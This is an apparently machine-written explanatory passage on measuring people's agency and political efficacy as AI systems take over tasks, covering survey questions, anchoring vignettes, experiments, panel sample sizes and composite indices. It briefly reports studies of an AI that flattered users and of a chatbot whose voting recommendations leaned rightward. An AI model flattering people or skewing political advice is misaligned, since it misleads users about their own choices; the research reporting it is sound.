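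A company could also use these measures to make people feel in control without giving them any. Binding depends partly on the delay between an action and its outcome, so a quicker confirmation sound might raise binding scores for a button that does nothing.

The scores are better suited to comparing groups than to judging individuals. In the ghost experiment, the average error for the first gap was −42 ms, but individual participants' averages had a standard deviation of about 100 ms. If those averages followed a bell curve, about a third of participants showed no shortening, even though they had all pressed the key themselves.

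### What the six people would show in the laboratory

Ines might show binding between her instruction and the agent's reply that it has placed the order, but not between her instruction and the food, which arrives hours later. A researcher who relied on the feeling of agency would wrongly record that Ines had lost agency. If asked how much she had caused the village shop's carrots to be in the box, Ines would rightly give herself a high rating.

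Martin taps "approve" and his phone confirms it at once, so he could have a normal binding score. He would also judge that he had approved the plan. But his tap is like pressing the space bar in the ghost experiment, because it starts something without determining what happens. If the researcher asked how much he had determined which investments the plan contains, he might give himself a low rating, which would reveal his loss of agency.

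The jobs website influences Yusuf's choice in roughly the way the Position Force influences a spectator's. He compares the jobs, picks one and clicks on it himself, with no sign that there was also an apprenticeship he never saw. Measuring binding or asking him to rate how freely he chose probably wouldn't reveal that he had missed this option.

Helen's form works like the Criss-Cross force. She fills it in freely and the computer displays a thank-you message, but the software sets her shifts regardless of what she wrote. Her intentional binding between sending the form and seeing the message would be intact. Her shifts arrive too late for the gap to be timed in milliseconds, and as long as she believes that her manager reads the form, she may credit the form for any good month.

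Researchers could compare in a laboratory how Rosa feels when she books by telephone and when she books through the AI system. The comparison could help the surgery design a better system, but it would not show that the surgery had closed the other ways of booking.

Tomas has gained the most, yet if he speaks his instructions, his binding score could be lower than Martin's. His judgement would be more accurate. He told the system to dispute the heating bill, the company reduced it, and he would say he caused the reduction.

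## Measuring political efficacy

*Political efficacy* is the belief that one can understand and take part in politics (*internal* efficacy) and that the government responds to people like oneself (*external* efficacy). A woman who is sure she can write a good letter to her representative, but also sure that nobody will read it, has high internal and low external efficacy.

American election researchers began asking about political efficacy in 1952. Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller analysed the answers in *The Voter Decides* (1954) and treated efficacy as a single feeling that individual action can affect politics. Later researchers separated confidence in oneself from confidence in the government, because people can have the first without the second.

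### The standard questions

The surveys that began this work are now called the American National Election Studies (ANES). The 2024 questionnaire (ANES, 2025) contains two statements about external efficacy and one question about internal efficacy. Understanding Society, a British panel survey, borrows other ANES statements in its *Questionnaire Module Main Survey*. The European Social Survey asks two differently worded questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, asks the same two in its Trust Survey, reported in *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026).

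| Survey | Internal efficacy | External efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| ANES | How often politics and government seem "so complicated that you can't really understand what's going on" | "Public officials don't care much what people like me think"; "People like me don't have any say about what the government does" |
| Understanding Society | "I think I am better informed about politics than most people" | Much the same two statements |
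| European Social Survey and OECD | "How confident are you in your own ability to participate in politics?" | How much the political system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does" |

The British statement is a poor choice for studying AI because respondents judge how informed they are relative to most people. If chatbots explained politics equally well to everyone, the answers might not change even though everyone was better informed.

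### Levels and trends

External efficacy has fallen sharply in the United States. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ANES statements into a score from 0 to 100, which averaged 68 in 1952, 47 in 2000 and 22 in 2024.

Some of the early fall may come from a change in the answer options. According to *Public Offices Don’t Care*, an online chart of one of the two statements, people could choose "neither agree nor disagree" only from 1988. Before then, someone who mildly disagreed that officials don't care had to either agree or disagree. This change can't explain the fall since 2000. The decline also began decades before chatbots, so AI can't explain it.

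An average of 22 also leaves little room for AI to lower it. A person who already scores zero can't score lower, even if she loses more influence.

The OECD found that in 2025, an average of 31 per cent of people across 33 member countries felt that the political system gave them a say, about one percentage point more than in 2023. Switzerland, at 65 per cent, was the only country where a majority felt this way. About 40 per cent of people were confident in their own ability to take part in politics, much the same as in 2023. The OECD counts any answer from 6 to 10 on its 0-to-10 scale as confident, so these percentages can miss a decline within that range.

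Different questions about influence can give very different results. In the same survey, 68 per cent said voting has a moderate or significant influence on what the government does, more than twice the share who felt they had a say. Answers about having a say may partly reflect people's general opinion of the government. OECD (2026) reports that trust is 47 percentage points higher among people who feel they have a say than among those who don't.

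### Different standards in China and Mexico

The most serious problem with these questions is that "some say" means different things to different people. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) compared answers from China and Mexico. Respondents in China rated their say in government higher than respondents in Mexico did, although China had no competitive national elections and Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades.

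King and colleagues corrected for this with *anchoring vignettes*, in which respondents rate invented people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. After the correction, the Mexican respondents had the higher political efficacy scores.

*Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses* (King, 2007) describes three people who lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Jane could vote for an opposition party that has made the same promise, but the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote, believes nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Respondents rate how much say each person has in getting the government to deal with issues that interest that person, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and answer the same question about themselves.

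The researcher then replaces each person's own rating with its position among the ratings they gave the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions:

| Own rating | New score |
|---|---|
| Below Moses | 1 |
| Same as Moses | 2 |
| Between Moses and Jane | 3 |
| Same as Jane | 4 |
| Between Jane and Alison | 5 |
| Same as Alison | 6 |
| Above Alison | 7 |

Suppose Lin and Diego give these answers, where 1 is no say at all and 5 is unlimited say:

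| | Own say | Moses | Jane | Alison | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | 3 (some) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Diego | 2 (little) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Lin rates her own say higher than Diego rates his, but she thinks even Moses has some say and puts herself level with him. Diego has a stricter standard for what counts as having a say, and puts himself level with Jane. After recoding, Diego ranks above Lin because Jane has more say than Moses.

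Some people give two vignettes the same rating or put them in an unexpected order. If Diego had given Moses a 2 as well, his self-rating of 2 would match both vignettes, and his new score could be anything from 2 to 4. The basic method counts such a person equally toward each possible score, which King calls "wrong, but simple". It also requires every respondent to rate every vignette, though a more complex statistical version does not.

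Vignettes could also reveal whether people's standards have shifted over time. If in five years Diego still rated himself a 2 but rated Moses a 2 and Jane a 3, his score relative to the vignettes would fall from 4 to 2.

### What the method assumes

The correction works only if people judge the vignettes by the same standard they apply to themselves. Someone who is generous to strangers and hard on herself will get a corrected score that is too low. All respondents must also understand each vignette the same way. That is doubtful for the vignette about Alison, because a person who has never seen an opposition candidate win may not believe that Alison's candidate will win, or that a win would bring Alison clean water.

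Teresa Bago d'Uva and co-authors tested both assumptions in 2011 with questions about the health of older people in England, and mostly rejected them. Their result does not show that the China–Mexico correction was wrong, but researchers who use vignettes about AI should test the assumptions. They can check, for instance, whether daily chatbot users and people who have never used one see the same distance between Moses and Jane.

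Even perfect vignettes correct only for differences in how people use the scale. If Lin believes that an official reads her letters when nobody does, her adjusted score will contain the same mistake as her original one.

### A vignette about an AI assistant

The following draft keeps the subject of drinking water, so that respondents can compare it with the others:

> Nina lacks clean drinking water and has told an AI assistant that this is the issue she cares about most. The assistant writes letters about it to her representative, and she sends them. Before each election, the assistant recommends a party, and she votes for that party. A computer program in her representative's office counts letters by subject, and nobody there reads them.

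Nina should not be one of the anchors, because respondents will probably disagree about whether she has more say than Jane. That disagreement is itself worth studying. Researchers could give a random half of respondents a version in which Nina writes the letters and picks the party herself. In each half, they could tell some people that nobody reads the letters and others that an official reads every one.

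If ratings depend mostly on who writes the letters, people think of political influence as direct control, whereas if ratings depend mostly on whether anyone reads the letters, they think of it as effective power. A researcher who doesn't know which meaning people have in mind can't tell what a fall in "say" among AI users means.

### What people ask AI to do in politics

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.3 million chatbot conversations from three public collections covering 2023 to 2025. About 3.9 per cent included something political, defined broadly to include dealing with public agencies. Users wanted information or an explanation in 64.7 per cent of the political messages. A further 13.0 per cent involved writing or editing a text, and 11.8 per cent involved working through a document. Only 9.4 per cent expressed an opinion or made an argument.

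These shares are approximate because human coders and the AI model that sorted the messages agreed on their purpose only 64 per cent of the time. The collections also don't represent all users. Among conversations that people chose to share publicly, 18.7 per cent were political, compared with 3.3 per cent in the largest collection.

Still, most of this use should raise internal efficacy. Someone who has had a ballot measure explained to her will probably find politics less complicated, and she may also come to feel heard. Zu found that American users became more likely to state opinions after news organisations called the 2024 presidential election, but arguing with a chatbot about the result does not convey an opinion to anyone who can act on it.

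Any effect of generative AI on national averages of political efficacy would be small so far. In the OECD's survey, 6 per cent of people got political information from generative AI. If using it this way made an extra tenth of them confident in their ability to take part in politics, the national figure would rise by 0.6 percentage points.

### Voting advice from a chatbot

A chatbot can also recommend a party. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. For taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, it received each person's position from 1 to 11 and how important the issue was to them from 1 to 5. It then named a party for each person. Atkinson and Saproza measured how badly a party fitted a voter as follows:

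Mismatch = Σ importance × |voter's position − party's position|

If a voter is at 9 on immigration and rates the issue's importance at 5, their mismatch with a party at 6 is 5 × (9 − 6) = 15. The party positions came from a survey of experts.

For just over half of the voters, Gemini chose a party that fitted them better than the one they had voted for. It chose the same party for just over a third and a worse-fitting one for about 12 per cent. The improvement was largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education, who might also have the most to gain in internal efficacy.

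The comparison favours Gemini, because it had information on only the three issues on which Atkinson and Saproza scored it, while voters may have cared about pensions, the war in Ukraine or a party's leader. A fairer test is whether Gemini picked the party with the smallest mismatch, which it did for just under 70 per cent of people. Its mistakes leaned to the right. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the sample, although the AfD was the best fit for about 19 per cent. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2 per cent, although Die Linke was the best fit for 5 per cent.

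Nobody in the study received this advice, so the study can't show how advice affects efficacy. But if Gemini recommended the wrong party to a voter, she would have no way of noticing. She might feel better informed than before and say so in a survey, even though her vote matched her views less well.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people either to a conversation with one of four chatbots, which argued for a position on immigration or the minimum wage, or to a placebo such as an unrelated video. Asking efficacy questions before and after such an experiment would show whether people feel more capable after a chatbot has changed their minds.

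### When everybody can write a good letter

AI makes it easy to write to a politician, but officials don't get more time to read the extra letters. Even before ChatGPT, politicians could not easily tell machine-written messages from human ones. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by people and some by the language model GPT-3. Legislators answered the machine-written emails only about two percentage points less often. They had little reason to suspect a machine then and may be warier now.

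Suppose residents of a town write to their councillors about broken street lights. After a few years, most use AI to write their letters, and the council uses AI to sort and answer them. To see whether letters still work, researchers have to measure *contact* (whether people write), *response* (whether anyone answers) and *effect* (whether writing changes what happens).

| | Before AI | With AI |
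|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 100 | 1,000 |
| Letters answered | 60% | 95% |
| Lights repaired within a month of a letter | 30% | 12% |
| Similar lights repaired without a letter | 10% | 10% |
| **Effect of a letter** | **20 points** | **2 points** |
| Extra repairs due to letters | 20 | 20 |

A resident's letter is now only a tenth as likely to make a difference, even though contact and response have both improved and a courteous answer within the hour may well make her feel that officials care.

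The council makes as many extra repairs as before, and it may now spread them more fairly if only confident, well-educated residents used to write. The 900 new writers have gained a small chance they didn't have, while the original 100 now have a smaller chance than before. No measure of individuals can settle whether citizens as a whole have kept their power.

Effect is the hardest of the three to measure, because people may write only about the worst streetlights. Researchers could recruit residents who have a problem to report, ask a random half to wait a month before writing, and compare repairs between the two groups. They should also change what some of the letters ask for, as in the test for effective power.

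Most surveys measure only whether people contact politicians or officials and whether they believe doing so has an effect. In the OECD's survey, 10 per cent of people had contacted a politician or official in the past year, and 35 per cent thought that contacting a politician could have a moderate or significant influence. If the town in the example had taken part, both figures could have risen.

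### Why external efficacy moves for other reasons

The resident might eventually notice that her letters don't work and report lower external efficacy, but a researcher would struggle to separate that change from the effect of ordinary politics. *The Effects of COVID-19 on External Political Efficacy* lists other influences from earlier studies, including whether a person's party has just won an election and whether a disaster has struck nearby. A scandal could have a similar effect. *A Nation Veering off Course*, which draws on a 2025 survey of more than 7,000 Americans, cites evidence that people who think society is getting worse may also feel less able to influence politics.

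Comparing AI users with non-users who support the same party would remove some of this. But it would also hide part of the loss, because a resident who writes her letters without AI competes with the same 999 others. A better study would compare towns where residents took up AI early with similar towns where they took it up late, and measure the effect of letters in both.

### What the six people would answer

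None of the six imaginary people has handed over a political decision, so the standard questions would mostly miss their gains and losses.

Helen's case is the closest to external efficacy, because she knows how to fill in her shift form but nobody acts on it. The ANES statements concern public officials, though, so her answers would be the same before and after the supermarket installed its scheduling software. A researcher could adapt one to read "Managers here don't care much what people like me want." Helen might agree more strongly after several months of unwanted shifts, or she might keep disagreeing because she likes her manager and believes he reads the form. Vignettes wouldn't correct for that belief, because they adjust for differences in what people count as having a say, and Helen is mistaken about what happens to her form. To detect her loss reliably, a researcher would have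 to measure whether what she writes on the form affects the shifts she gets.

If Rosa thinks of her surgery as part of the government, then after it closes its desk and telephone line she might agree more strongly that public officials don't care about people like her. A researcher would then record a real loss but couldn't tell it from annoyance about taxes. Yusuf might blame the government for a poor choice of jobs, which would lower his external efficacy for the wrong reason.

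Ines and Martin would have no reason to change their answers, so the questions would correctly show no loss for Ines but fail to detect Martin's.

Tomas can now read and answer letters from his council without waiting for his neighbour. He would probably, and rightly, find government less complicated and feel more confident about taking part. But if he wrote to his councillor about a street light, his would be one of the thousand letters.

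## Checking that a measure detects loss, and combining measures

If a town's average rating of personal control stays level for five years, its residents may have kept their control, or the survey question may be unable to detect the loss. A researcher has to rule out the second explanation before relying on the question.

Health researchers face the same problem with questionnaires about pain or disability. In *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010) call sensitivity to change over time *responsiveness*, and advise researchers to state in advance which way a score should move and by how much. Predicting only the direction is too weak a test, because even a trivial change is statistically significant in a large enough sample. Researchers often neglect to test responsiveness. *Psychometric properties of patient-reported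 outcome measures for health-related quality of life*, a review of questionnaires for people with a blood cancer, found evidence of responsiveness less often than evidence that answers to related questions agreed.

Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, objected that researchers seldom know the true change. He proposed that they give two questionnaires to the same people and prefer the one whose scores change more. In a reply published with the article, Mokkink and three colleagues imagined a treatment that researchers expect to have a moderate effect. Three questionnaires show effects of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). Mokkink and colleagues would trust the one showing 0.4, because the one showing 0.8 may register change in people who haven't changed. The reply is right about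 agency, because a count of self-made decisions would fall sharply when Ines hands over her shopping, even though she still gets what she wants.

### Assigning people to delegate

The most direct check is to create a loss and see whether the measure detects it. Suppose researchers recruit people who plan their own dinners and randomly divide them into three groups for six weeks. One group keeps planning dinners as before. Another uses an AI assistant that follows their requests. The third uses an assistant that looks identical but ignores half of their requests and substitutes popular meals. Everyone agrees beforehand that they might get an unreliable assistant, and the loss affects only their dinners.

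| Measure | No assistant | Assistant that follows requests | Assistant that ignores half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dinners the person picks | Same | Down | Down |
| Whether dinner changes when the request does | Same | Same | Down |
| Rating of control over what one eats | Same | Same or slightly down | Down |

A measure of effective power fails if it doesn't distinguish between the two assistants. If it falls equally with both, it is only measuring delegation, and if it stays level with both, it has failed to detect a loss that the researchers caused. They should check the assistant's log before rejecting a measure, since a level score could also mean the assistant followed more requests than they intended.

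Researchers have run similar experiments on other questions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them, a neutral one, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

A test of a measure needs a group without AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine combinations of topic and voice or text, and had them talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly and people also socialised less, but everyone was using a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, but they chose how long to use it, so the longer use may not have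 caused the loneliness. A test should therefore compare people by assigned group, not by how much they delegated.

Being told to delegate also differs from wanting to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a person's. In the dinner experiment, a fall in felt autonomy might likewise come from resentment at having to use an assistant, so researchers should ask beforehand who wants one and analyse the two groups separately. Shi and colleagues also found that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a person, so an experiment can change how much people want to delegate, which is another reason to ask before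 it begins.

Six weeks is too short for most skills to fade, so a test of unassisted skill that shows no change has not failed this check.

### Comparing groups that already differ

Comparing existing groups is cheaper, provided researchers know from other evidence that one group has less agency. Suppose a supermarket chain's records show that staff get the shifts they request 70 per cent of the time in branches where managers read the request forms, and 30 per cent of the time in branches where software assigns shifts without using the forms. Researchers might predict that ratings of control over working hours will be at least half a standard deviation lower in the software branches. The measure fails if ratings there are about the same or higher, or if the difference disappears when researchers compare staff with the same pay and contracts.

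Gallup's question about freedom in life would fail such a test as a measure of political freedom, since satisfaction is much higher in Cambodia and Vietnam than in Greece. It could still pass as a measure of something else, so researchers have to state what the question is supposed to measure when they make the prediction.

Heavy and light users of AI are a bad choice of groups to compare. Heavy use can accompany a gain, as for Tomas, or a loss, as for Martin, so nobody knows in advance which group should have the higher average score.

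A measure can also distinguish between groups without detecting change. People in secure, well-paid jobs may rate their freedom higher than people in insecure ones, yet give the same rating after an AI system takes over their finances. A better test uses a group whose circumstances are about to change. If a health service closes its telephone lines in one district this year and in another next year, researchers can ask people in both districts how much control they have over booking, before and after the first closure, and compare the changes. If the closure doesn't change the answers, the question has failed as a measure.

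### Taking AI away for a while

During a temporary withdrawal, researchers know that people have stopped using AI, so they can check several measures at once. The share of decisions people report making themselves should rise. If it doesn't, even though logs confirm that they used no AI, they were probably counting the AI's decisions as their own before the withdrawal. People who said they could manage without AI should manage better than those who said they couldn't. If both groups finish the same share of their tasks, the survey question can't replace a test of fallback capability.

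Felt autonomy is harder to predict because taking AI away removes both help and pressure to use it. Someone whose manager insists on AI may feel freer without it, while someone who depends on it to read may feel trapped. These changes could cancel out in the average, so a scale of felt autonomy fails only if neither group's score changes.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial relevant to this check. The researchers paid 625 American users of ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

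At the end of the two weeks, autonomy and competence scores did not differ clearly between the groups. Two weeks later, when people could use AI again, both scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher among those who had given it up for longer. People may have felt more capable after finding that they could stop, or the benefits may have taken time to appear. The delay makes it hard to say what the scales detected, and a study that stopped measuring at the end of the withdrawal would have reported no effect.

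Dropout may also have influenced the result. About 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group left before the end, and only 442 people answered the later survey. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so the earlier lack of a clear difference doesn't rule out a change of 0.1 standard deviations.

The people who most need testing may refuse to take part. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it paid programmers to do randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. More programmers refused to take part than in its earlier study, though lower pay probably put some off too. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided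 submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Oh and colleagues had to exclude one of 11 recruits even from their small Korean diary study, for not following the rules.

Before assigning anyone to a group, researchers should ask everyone how much money they would need to go without AI for a week. The answers show who is missing from the trial. People who ask for too much could try an afternoon without AI instead.

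### Checking that questions keep their meaning

A measure can also change when people's agency has not, because people have come to interpret a question differently. Suppose a survey measures confidence in dealing with officials using five statements, each rated from 1 to 5, including "I can write a good letter of complaint." In the first wave, people who average 3 on the other four statements also average 3 on this one. Two years later, people who average 3 on the other four give it an average of 4.1, because they now count letters a chatbot writes for them as their own. Their average across all five statements is 0.22 higher than in the first wave, although their average on the other four is the same.

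Statisticians test for this by checking *measurement invariance*. They fit a model in which the five statements reflect one underlying level of confidence, and require each statement to have the same relationship to that level in both waves. If this model fits the answers much worse than one in which the relationships can change, they look for the statement responsible. They can then leave that statement out and recalculate the trend. If the trend disappears, or if most of the statements have shifted, the scale can't be used to compare the two waves.

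The test needs several statements, so it can't check a single question about freedom of choice. It can also miss a shift that affects all the statements equally, as when people come to expect less control over everything. Anchoring vignettes are better at detecting such a shift.

Some questions are likely to fail because of their wording. A questionnaire in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) includes the statement "I developed negative self-perception and loss of autonomy due to my AI use." The statement combines two harms with a claim about their cause, so someone could agree because of any one part. Its meaning will also change as "my AI use" expands from chatting to having an agent pay the bills.

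### How many people a panel needs

A sensitive measure can still miss a loss if too few people answer. Suppose researchers question the same people twice and want to detect a change in the average of 0.1 standard deviations. The number of people who must answer both times is

*n* = 2(1 − *r*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the change in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between people's scores in the two waves. The 1.96 comes from using a 5 per cent test, which wrongly reports a change in one study out of twenty when there is none. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80 per cent *power*, meaning that four studies out of five would detect a change of this size if it were real. With a correlation of 0.6,

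*n* = 2 × 0.4 × 7.84 / 0.01 ≈ 630

If the correlation were only 0.3, they would need about 1,100 people. With a new sample each time instead of a panel, they would need about 1,570 people in each wave, because differences between the people in the two samples would add to the uncertainty.

A high correlation between scores from different years may be a bad sign. A scale that measures a fixed trait gives nearly the same scores every year, so the formula gives a very small sample size for the panel. That calculation assumes that the scale would move by 0.1 if agency did, which only the earlier checks can establish.

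Dropout raises the number of people researchers need to recruit. If 30 per cent leave between the waves, researchers need 630 / 0.7 = 900 at the start. If 15 per cent leave each year, a panel must begin with about 1,200 people to have 630 left after four years. Recruiting more people keeps the sample large enough but doesn't correct any bias. If the people who leave are those who have handed most of their daily decisions over to AI, the average will understate the loss of agency, however many others remain.

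Detecting a change within a small group requires a much larger panel. If people over 75 make up a tenth of the panel, detecting a change of 0.1 among them would take 630 of them, and so 6,300 people in all, or 9,000 if 30 per cent drop out. Recruiting extra people over 75 is cheaper than enlarging the whole panel. Showing that AI users lost 0.1 more than non-users takes about 1,250 people in each group, because both averages are uncertain.

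Researchers should still look at small groups when they suspect a concentrated loss. If one person in ten loses one standard deviation and nobody else changes, the average falls by only 0.1 standard deviations. The loss would be obvious among the 63 people affected, but only if the researchers knew which group to examine.

### Counting shortfalls in one index

A panel might produce a dozen results for each person, which researchers can publish separately or combine into one index. The best-developed way to combine them is the *Alkire-Foster method*, designed to measure poverty as a lack of several things at once, such as schooling, clean water and health. Alkire and Foster (2009) suggest in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* that the method's main index can also be read as a measure of "unfreedom".

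*Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, explains that the method has two kinds of cutoff. One is set for each indicator and determines whether a person falls short on it. The other is the number of shortfalls a person must have to be counted in the index. Suppose researchers choose five equally weighted indicators of agency and count anyone who falls short on at least two. Of 1,000 people, 200 reach that cutoff, and they fall short on three indicators on average.

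Share of people counted: *H* = 200 / 1,000 = 0.2

Average share of indicators on which they fall short: *A* = 3 / 5 = 0.6

Index: *H* × *A* = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The index is the number of shortfalls among the 200 people as a share of the maximum possible for all 1,000. If all 1,000 people fell short on all five indicators, there would be 5,000 shortfalls. The 200 people have 600, so the index is 12 per cent.

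The best argument for the method is that it shows whether losses fall on the same people. Suppose researchers studied 1,000 people and published five separate figures, each showing that 12 per cent fall short on one indicator. Those figures would fit 600 people with one shortfall each, or 120 people with all five. The index would be 0 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. To calculate it, researchers need all five results for each person, so they can't take the data on options from one survey and the fallback tests from another.

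To try the index on the six people, suppose a person falls short if the result doesn't depend on what they want, if they consider fewer than two kinds of option, if they couldn't manage without an AI system that is now involved, if they can't reverse the decision, or if their Relative Autonomy Index is below zero.

| Person | Shortfalls before | Shortfalls now | Indicators on which they fall short now | Counted now? |
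|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 | 1 | Options considered | No |
| Martin | 0 | 2 | Result, options considered | Yes |
| Yusuf | 0 | 0 or 1 | Managing without the system, if no other site lists every vacancy | No |
| Rosa | 0 | 1 | Managing without the system | No |
| Helen | 0 | 2 | Result, managing without the system | Yes |
| Tomas | 2 | 1 | Managing without the system | No |

The index for the six rises from 0.07 to 0.13. It correctly adds Martin and Helen, drops Tomas and is unaffected by the false alarm about Ines. But it also leaves out Rosa, because having no other way to see a doctor counts as only one shortfall.

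### What the index hides

An index of 0.12 could describe 200 people with three shortfalls each, 300 with two or 120 with five. Researchers should therefore always publish *H* and *A* with the index. They can also break it down by region, age group or indicator, which Alkire and colleagues stress as an advantage.

A breakdown doesn't show the shortfalls of people below the cutoff, which the method deliberately leaves out. If the other 800 people had no shortfalls and then each lost the ability to manage without AI, the index would stay at 0.12. This suits a measure of poverty, which should ignore people who aren't poor, but it is a serious fault in an early warning of widespread dependence.

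The weights can determine whether things seem to be getting better or worse. In this example, the index counts everyone with at least one shortfall, so it equals the weighted average of the five rates.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Fall short on options | 40% | 20% |
| Fall short on fallback capability | 20% | 35% |
| Fall short on each of the other three | 10% | 10% |
| **Index with equal weights (0.2 each)** | **0.18** | **0.17** |
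| **Index with 0.4 for fallback capability and 0.15 for the rest** | **0.185** | **0.215** |

The combined measure improves slightly under equal weights but clearly declines when fallback capability is weighted more heavily. The economist Martin Ravallion made this objection to the United Nations' poverty index in Oxfam's *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, comparing such an index to adding up "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price. Market prices can provide the weights when economists add up what a household consumes, but being able to cancel a decision has no market price.

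Defenders of an index can reply that people who read five separate figures also weigh them, only less openly. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* treats indicators, cutoffs and weights as choices that the designers of a poverty measure have to make after choosing a method. The defenders' point is a good reason to state the weights, but not to leave out the separate figures. If reasonable choices of weights give different directions of change, researchers should say so instead of reporting a single trend.

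For agency, it is better to publish the separate measures first, with a table of how many people fall short on none, one, two and so on. The table shows whether the same people fall short on several measures, and it needs no weights. Researchers can add an index for readers who want one number. They should run the sensitivity checks on each indicator separately, because a combined score can respond correctly to a loss of agency even if one of its indicators never responds.

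### When companies are judged by the index

An index becomes less trustworthy once a regulator uses it to judge companies, because the companies then have a reason to improve their scores by any means. Economists call this *Goodhart's law*. A company could require an extra tap before each purchase so that people seem to make more decisions, or add a cancel button that few people find.

The cutoff also gives companies an incentive to help people who have fewer shortfalls. Suppose that of the 200 people counted, 100 have two shortfalls and 100 have four. If a company removes one shortfall from each person who has four, the index falls from 0.12 to 0.10. If it instead removes one from each person who has two, the index falls twice as much, to 0.08, because those people drop below the cutoff and their remaining shortfalls are no longer counted.

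A regulator can reduce such gaming by having outsiders test products without warning, for example by changing a request and checking whether the result changes. It should also keep some measures out of the official score. If the score improves while those measures get worse, companies have probably learned how to raise the score without helping people.

### When measures disagree

Separate measures will often move in different directions. Suppose average felt autonomy rises by 0.1 standard deviations over two years while fallback capability falls by the same amount. Researchers should first check whether both changes happened to the same people. The two measures don't conflict if, for example, office workers feel freer because AI has taken over their paperwork, while older people have lost the telephone lines they relied on.

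If the same people feel freer but are less able to do without AI, the next thing to check is their effective power. If the system still does what they ask, they have probably gained a useful service and become dependent on it, and the urgent question is whether they could switch to another supplier. If changing their requests doesn't change what they get, their sense of freedom is misleading, and they may not find out until something goes wrong.

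AI can increase a person's sense of agency while also making them likely to defer to it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that his agency has in many ways grown, because AI lets him build apps and simulations he never thought he could. He also writes down his own ideas before asking a model, because he expects to accept whatever it gives him. A rating of felt agency would record the growth but miss this tendency to defer.

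| What the measures show | A likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Self-made decisions fall, effective power holds | People are delegating to a system that follows their wishes | Whether they wanted to, and can take the decisions back |
| Felt control falls, options and effective power hold | People expect more, or the researchers tested the wrong decisions | Vignettes, and which decisions people had in mind |
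| Options shown rise, kinds considered fall | The list is too long, or people accept the top suggestion | What people open before choosing |
| Assisted scores rise, unassisted scores fall | The system is good and skills are fading | Whether people still notice its mistakes |

Measures can also give different results because they cover different lengths of time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users put them in a better mood than one designed to avoid it. The improvement shrank over repeated conversations and brought no lasting gain in wellbeing. Similarly, someone's relief at handing over a decision today is weak evidence of how free they will feel in a year.

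### Why individual scores do not add up to collective influence

Even a complete set of individual measures would not show how much influence people have together. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters elects a mayor, and 600 of them use the same AI assistant and would vote for whichever candidate it recommended. Each of them could ignore the advice, so each has full effective power over their own vote. But the assistant's recommendation decides the election, and the average of the 1,000 individual scores would not show this.

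Influence can also increase. If a hundred tenants let an association negotiate their rents, each gives up some direct control, but together they may get a reduction that none could have got alone.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model collective influence with *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their model is built on *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would no longer be decisive if any one member left. *One Person, One Vote?*, a textbook chapter on voting, defines a minimal winning coalition the same way.

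Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

| Members | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Those made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people, after the committee loses two seats | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |
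| Two people and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 |

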